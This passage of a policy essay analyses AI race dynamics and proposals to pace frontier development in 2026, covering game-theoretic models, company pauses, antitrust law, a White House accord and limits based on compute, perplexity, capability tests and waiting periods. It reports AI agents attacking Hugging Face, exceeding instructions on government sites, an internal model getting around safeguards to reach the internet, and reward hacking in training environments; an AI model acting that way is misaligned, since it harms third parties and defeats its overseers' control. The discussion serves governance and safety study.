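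Recursive self-improvement would make this worse, since a short period of cheating could then produce a lead that no later punishment would undo. The threat of punishment is also somewhat doubtful, because racing permanently hurts the punishing developer, which may prefer to forgive the cheat and negotiate again. A developer that expects to be forgiven will be less afraid of being caught.

### The race to the precipice

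In the calculations so far, developers have only two options, but *Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models developers who can choose how much safety to sacrifice. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so higher capability and lower safety both help a team win. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

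A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures enmity from 0 to 1, where 1 means a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

The equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own choice, depends on what the teams know. Safety can never exceed 1, but below that limit the formulas are:

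| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | s = μ/(ne) |
| Only its own capability | s = c/(ne − e + 1) |
| Everybody's capability | s = Δ/e for the leader, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up |

When capabilities are public, the runner-up can draw level with the leader by being less safe by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, winning this way gives the runner-up a payoff of s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e). Overtaking is worthwhile when es is greater than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With full enmity (e = 1), that maximum is Δ, the size of the leader's lead.

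Setting e = 1 and μ = 3 gives these average probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everybody's capability | 30% | 54% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they make the race closer. They can lower it when teams know only their own capability and care little about losing, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so has more room to be safe. Armstrong and his co-authors also concluded, to their surprise, that giving teams more information raises the danger. Weak teams that know they are weak take more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But more information does not always raise the risk. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 60 percent when teams know nothing, 72 percent when they know their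 own capability, and 67 percent when everything is public.

The finding about information is a reason to be careful with rankings of who is ahead. It is a weak argument against inspectors, because the model contains no agreement for them to inspect. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas developers in 2026 release new models every few months and rarely hold a lead for long. A company can also cause harm well before it wins, as happened when the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. The model is most useful for its account of enmity and narrow leads, both of which appear in what the developers said and did that autumn.

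### The statements of 12 September 2026

OpenAI had already slowed its own work during the summer, halting development in July after the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its coming model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, and it was pausing some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Eleven days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers might need to slow down because AI was automating research while monitoring grew less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity.

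Four industry leaders expressed support for pacing frontier AI development within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, according to Berkowitz. At 10 a.m. in Washington, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

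Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

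The Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in its own development persuaded Amodei to go further than Anthropic's earlier policies. In an earlier essay, he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on.

The statements fit a stag hunt, in which worried developers would stop if others did too. They fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because a developer that means to race also wants its rivals to slow down. Agreeing in public is easy, and it was also politically useful, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

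That same night, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which means an industry bending rules to its own advantage. Sacks had also spent the day promoting the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. If he is right about that, a developer could refuse his dare for the same reason. Still, a developer can take some steps alone without giving up too much, and whether it takes them is better evidence of its sincerity than what it posts.

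Altman seemed to accept the point. He welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, so that it could do its safety work as a private company. This sacrifice was limited, since by the end of the month OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

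Anthropic kept to its plan to sell shares. The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks this is a reason not to rely on its chief executive, Dario Amodei, however sincere he is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. In a summary of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison between evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators would detect cheating sooner but would not increase the penalty for it.

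Amodei offers a partial answer, which he calls a "race to the top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. This plausibly works for practices a company can adopt without falling behind. A long halt is different because many of the people Anthropic wants to recruit want to build new models. Amodei also concedes that the effect is stronger for a company in the lead and that leading accelerates the whole field.

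### Two developers that did stop, briefly

On Friday 25 September, thirteen days after Sacks's challenge, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education service, and in another they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause more directly to an internal model that had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

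According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the newest models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards, a judgment it would make itself. It also said it expected to pause again as AI developed. Customers saw little sign of a halt, because ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other developers continued, and four days later the company presented new products, including a personal assistant, designed to make its AI more persistent and independent.

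On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January or later. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. No incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before new frontier models can help to improve their successors.

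Outsiders have trouble telling how much Anthropic gave up. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its chips to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought an employee would expose a fake delay because it would be so outrageous. Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of capability researchers to safety work, which is a sacrifice and harder to pass off as part of the normal cycle. All three observations are reasonable, but to settle the matter, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic used its chips in November and December and what it had planned for them before the announcement.

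OpenAI's pauses are easier to explain. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's systems has reason to stop even if its rivals do not, because it faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps worse if there is another incident. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a developer will give up time when nothing has gone wrong. But OpenAI had also lost time that autumn, and Dearnaley estimated that it had slowed down by about as much as Anthropic was now proposing to. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest competitor by delaying, and the two companies had roughly matched each other's slowdown without an agreement.

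### Promises to halt in safety frameworks

Developers have also promised to stop under certain conditions, in documents they call safety frameworks. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety standards those models required. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that the companies themselves would set.

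Later versions of developers' safety policies made more allowance for rivals. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a comparable clause that applies if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause alone. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

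The payoff tables predict this. An unconditional promise to stop is hard to believe from a company in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise that depends on what rivals do is easier to believe. But the conditions also make the promises fragile, because if each company may relax its safeguards once a competitor does, one careless developer can release all the others from their promises. Anthropic's 2026 condition adds another problem, since two companies that each believe they are slightly behind would both keep developing.

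OpenAI made some use of one of these clauses with Astra. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold, along with the Hugging Face attack, as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. To its credit, OpenAI slowed down before it was certain. But it also wrote the threshold, ran the tests, and decided how to respond to an uncertain result. If it had decided not to slow down, nobody outside the company could have used the framework to make it stop.

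### Whether rivals would overtake

The most common argument against stopping alone is that somebody less careful would take the lead. Amodei applies it to countries, arguing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, while American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

A lead therefore limits how long developers can pause or slow down. If the lead is nine months, American developers would use it up in nine months by stopping completely, or in eighteen by working at half speed. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the national lead if every other American developer matched it. On these figures, American developers could just about pause for six months without losing their lead, but they could not pause for the decades that some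 advocates of a halt have in mind unless China paused too.

But the followers' speed may depend partly on the leader. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, or try to steal the weights. Dearnaley thinks American developers have recently made distillation harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If the leader stopped, followers who learn from it would have less to learn, so they might take longer to catch up than the number of months they are now behind. Anthropic's effort to protect its weights could also slow them down.

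Governments can lengthen the lead too. Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, argues that democracies must stay ahead and that they already have a substantial lead in compute. Amodei therefore wants the United States to hold firm on chip export controls while it pursues coordination with China. In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, enmity makes rivals take more risks, and the controls may add to that enmity. But in the same model, a wider lead gives the leader more room for caution. Which effect is larger will depend on how much the controls slow China down.

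Being overtaken by an American rival is less serious for the world but no less serious for the company, which may lose customers and investors. The new leader may be more reckless or more careful than the old one. The developer that stopped would keep its chip contracts and everything it had learned, and it would keep its staff for a while. OpenAI stopped twice within three months and remained one of the leading developers, so a company can evidently survive short pauses. But this is weak evidence about how a company would fare if it halted alone for a year, which no leading developer has tried.

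Asked about a slowdown in late September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China "by a lot". By Amodei's reasoning, however, a large lead is what would let the country slow down without falling behind. The two men differ less about the size of the lead than about whether there is a danger serious enough to justify giving up some of it.

### The antitrust obstacle

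If stopping alone is costly, developers could agree to stop together, but American law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement to limit output without considering whether it did any good. An agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back better models would look much like a cartel. Executives who violate the law can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

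Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' rule against competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Agreements about research can also break the law. In 1969 the government sued the American car manufacturers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the settlement forbade such agreements. AI developers who agreed to pause would be allowing time for safety technology to be developed, rather than holding it back as the car makers did, but their lawyers would not want to rely on that distinction without some assurance from the government.

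The law still allows each developer to slow down on its own, even after noticing that a competitor has done so. Developers may generally exchange information about security flaws and work on common safety standards, if they avoid prices, release dates and production plans. They run into legal trouble when they promise each other how fast to train or when to release. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposed combining collective action by developers with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier.

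An antitrust exemption would remove the legal danger, but it might also leave everybody else less protected. If companies could lawfully agree to release better models more slowly, they might also be able to charge more for their existing ones. They could set safety standards that suit their own methods and that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They do not reject safety talks as such, and they propose a way to structure them until there is "real leadership" in Washington.

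Altman's statement that OpenAI could begin without an exemption gives their suspicion some support. Most of what developers promised in September, including embedded evaluators, needs no agreement between competitors. A joint cap or a common schedule of pauses does face the obstacle, but a narrow exemption for these seems more defensible than a general one. It could cover only specified safety limits, expire after a fixed time, and require a government official to attend the talks and publish the results. Competitors would still be limiting output together, but they would find it harder to hide a commercial bargain inside a safety agreement.

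### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The agreement the developers actually signed does not limit output at all. On 29 September 2026, at the White House, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump prefers for AI. The executives were Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

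- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

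The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of them already followed some of these practices. The practices had not always worked. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a mechanism for isolating its models from the internet, but the model got around it. The outside audits could help if the auditors are free to publish what they find. But the accord does not require a company to stop training after a bad audit, and it does not limit how fast a company may proceed after a good one.

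The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. For now, a company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an independent auditor might face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving its customers, but a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably face only embarrassment. Signing the accord doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law either. A president can tell the Justice Department not to bring a case, but only Congress can take away the right of competitors and customers to sue.

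Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks, who had dared the companies two and a half weeks earlier to act on their own, said they were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. But the accord let all of them keep training at full speed, and no Chinese developer had signed it.

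## Where to draw the line: limits on compute, capability and speed

Unlike the White House accord, an agreement to limit training would need a measurable boundary, so that people could tell whether a developer had crossed it. The proposals of late 2026 would limit the compute used to train a model, the model's capability, or the speed at which one model helps to build the next. The table lists capability twice because a score for predicting text and a test of hacking ability work very differently as limits.

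| Limit on | What it measures | Who could check it | How to comply on paper while capabilities grow | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Anyone with reliable records of the chips | Shift work to stages the limit leaves out | Fast, because better methods need fewer operations |
| Prediction score | How well a pretrained model predicts text | Auditors with the model and its training code | Spoil the score, or improve the model in later training | Slowly for pretraining, but it misses later stages |
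| Dangerous abilities | Results on tests, such as hacking tasks | Evaluators with full access to the model | Test half-heartedly | Fast, because models outgrow the tests |
| Speed | Days before a new model may help build its successor | Someone who can see how staff use the model | Give the research another label | Slowly, but each step can get bigger |

### Compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of the compute needed to train one is

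C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part.) For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens,

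C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

which is also the level above which Scher and colleagues would forbid training.

A developer knows the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before a run starts, so it can tell in advance whether the run would break the limit. An outsider can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. An Nvidia H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a thousand H100s would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it could have used them all on one run, it would have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in less than half an hour.

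The main weakness of a fixed compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less compute each year. That is twice the older estimate behind the overhang calculation. A much higher estimate, of 60 times a year, appears in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. The differences compound quickly:

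| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years, in today's FLOP | Limit that would hold capability steady after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

A critic of the highest estimate objected that it depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient compared with them. The lower estimates are probably a better guide for setting a cap, since a developer working under a cap would already be using its best methods.

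A regulator could lower the limit every year to keep up. After two years at the sixfold rate, however, a thousand H100s could reach the new limit in under a day, so inspectors would have to watch many more companies and perhaps universities. A cap might also slow gains in efficiency. Pachocki (2026) observes in *An Alien Mind* that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. But the cap would have this effect only if it covered experiments as well as final training runs.

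The 6 × N × D formula also counts only pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in the United States, Europe, Britain and China largely assumed more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. One of these is to let a finished model reason for longer before it answers, which takes more compute with each use but adds nothing to the model's training total.

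Reinforcement learning is easier to constrain with a limit on all training compute, because it uses a great deal of compute itself. A model can learn something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write out a long attempt at a problem and learn only whether the attempt succeeded. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the gain at less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens for the long chains of reasoning in early reasoning models. Just generating 10,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

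### Perplexity

A limit on capability still holds as methods become more efficient, because a developer with better methods reaches the same limit sooner. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in favour of perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

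Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each position in a test document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For n tokens, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

and the perplexity is e^L. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three tokens, its loss is about 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15. On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

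*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives as an example of a milestone a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

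He did publish OpenAI's own scores, which companies rarely reveal. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures from his post. They are log-perplexities, which is another name for the loss:

| Model or range | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 |
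| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

The drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would be smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki thinks a new burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, so a limit above 0.70 might soon force developers to stop.

One good reason to limit pretraining in particular is that it can make models harder to monitor. Pachocki wrote in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. Perplexity measures some of this hidden ability. It does not improve when a model reasons at length, so a lower score means that the model can do more without writing out its reasoning.

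Developers can also forecast the loss before training has gone far. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 shortly after the training run began, using a curve it had fitted to smaller runs, some with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The curve in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where C is compute, a and b come from the smaller runs, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The forecast was very accurate. A developer could therefore see that a planned run would cross a limit and call it off, without having to build a dangerous model first.

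Nobody can forecast this way what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so any first limit would be partly a guess. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki lists the unknown floor, the value of c, among the weaknesses of his proposal.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, rising over time, on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people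 could still monitor what models do. They did not say where that threshold should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that limits do not yet restrain anyone if they have no starting value and can always rise. Requiring developers to prove that their safeguards work would still be a real change, since in most countries they can now train a model without proving anything. But someone other than the developer would have to judge the proof.

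### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Readers cannot tell from the two curves which company is ahead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

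This problem looks solvable. OpenAI tests its models on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord raised the concern that recent models may score well partly because developers now train them on more code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test documents. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters rather than tokens.

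Kaplan's more serious objection is that the loss ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the scores of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
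| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. OpenAI's graph supports Kaplan here. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without breaking it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a different index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

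A cap on pretraining would also encourage companies to put even more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model that finds a loophole in a task gets rewarded for using it, and may then look for loopholes elsewhere.

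Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he calculated the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, then fitted a linear model to predict capability from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. The ratio hardly changed when he measured the loss on web text instead of code.

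On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and chips to the later stages. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for closed models such as OpenAI's. Still, halving the speed would be a large reduction for people who want to slow AI development, though it would not satisfy those who want to halt it.

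Kaplan also warns that developers could cheat with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z and so gives it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, and the model can pass any cap however capable it is. An auditor would spot that immediately, but a subtler change, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once, might be hard to distinguish from an honest change in method.

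Auditors would need to read the training code and data. They could also give the model extra training to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst cheating and the standard to improve with experience. They worry more about an overhang of unused research methods, which could also leak to rivals.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the cap, even in Pachocki's incomplete form, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it, because companies that had accepted one shared limit could add others. This is a fair argument for a first step, but they also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a cap on perplexity would come too late to prevent recursive self-improvement.

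### Tests of dangerous abilities

Perplexity is not directly connected to harm. A limit could instead depend on whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended computers or do AI research on its own. Developers' safety frameworks already use such triggers, and Pachocki wants governments or other bodies to turn them into "widely mandated safety bars". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

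A capability test like this takes account of every stage of training, and politicians can understand its purpose. But someone must build the model before anyone can test it. Testing can also be dangerous in itself, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Developers can reduce this risk by testing partly trained models, but an ability may still appear between tests.

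Failing to find an ability is also weak evidence that a model lacks it. A developer that will have to stop if its model does well on a test has a reason to want a low score, and can get one by giving the model too little time or poor tools. OpenAI dealt with some of this uncertainty when it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Requiring a developer to stop unless it can show that an ability is absent is much stricter than requiring it to stop once somebody proves the ability is present. Strong models would trigger the stricter rule often, and sometimes wrongly.

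The tests also become outdated quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while pretraining loss has remained useful. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities that matter most for recursive self-improvement were also getting harder to measure.

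METR took a more direct approach in its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It had unusually good access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But even with the full evidence, researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it, so a limit that depended on their judgment would have been difficult to apply.

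Kaplan would keep the loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Cheating on all four would be harder than cheating on one. But the measures would have disagreed for GPT-4.5 and o3, and the developers would still have to agree on what happens in such cases.

### Waiting periods

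Amodei would limit speed with a law that makes a developer wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He does not object to companies using AI for routine jobs such as filtering training data, as they have long done, but he thinks it would be dangerous if models one day built their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. The required wait is meant to draw a line between the two.

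Anthropic's 14-day period starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Amodei calls the period an experiment and "a first small step".

The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI research is going. Suppose that a developer cannot start on the next model without the new one's help. If the work takes 90 days and the wait is 14, a new generation arrives every 104 days. The number of generations a year would then be:

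| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's rule makes little difference at the slower pace. If AI could build its successor in ten days, the same rule would cut the number of generations by more than half, and the 90-day version would cut it by nine tenths. A waiting period would therefore slow runaway self-improvement much more than it would slow today's development. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. The rule also does not limit how much capability can increase from one generation to the next.

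Häggström finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes, generously in his view, that AI would take six more generations to get beyond Anthropic's control and that no progress would happen during the waits. Anthropic's rule would then delay a catastrophe by 84 days (6 × 14). On the same assumptions, the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

Häggström also objects that Amodei will adopt the longer period only if OpenAI and other competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei does not believe he is on such a course, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might lose its lead if it alone waited 90 days. That explains why Amodei wants a law for the longer period, but not why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than, say, 30.

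The 84 days would be more useful if people used them to find and fix problems. Two weeks might be long enough for evaluators to find an obvious problem in a new model before it starts to influence the next one, but it is probably too short to fix a difficult problem. The rule does not require the developer to wait longer if evaluators find one.

Deciding what a model may do during those days is harder than counting them. Anthropic's promise covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so whether it applies depends on the purpose of the work. The new model might still be allowed to do alignment research, but by Pachocki's account, progress in alignment has usually been closely entangled with progress in capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trained models to behave better and also made AI assistants useful. Even an honest researcher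 could therefore have trouble deciding whether the promise covers a project.

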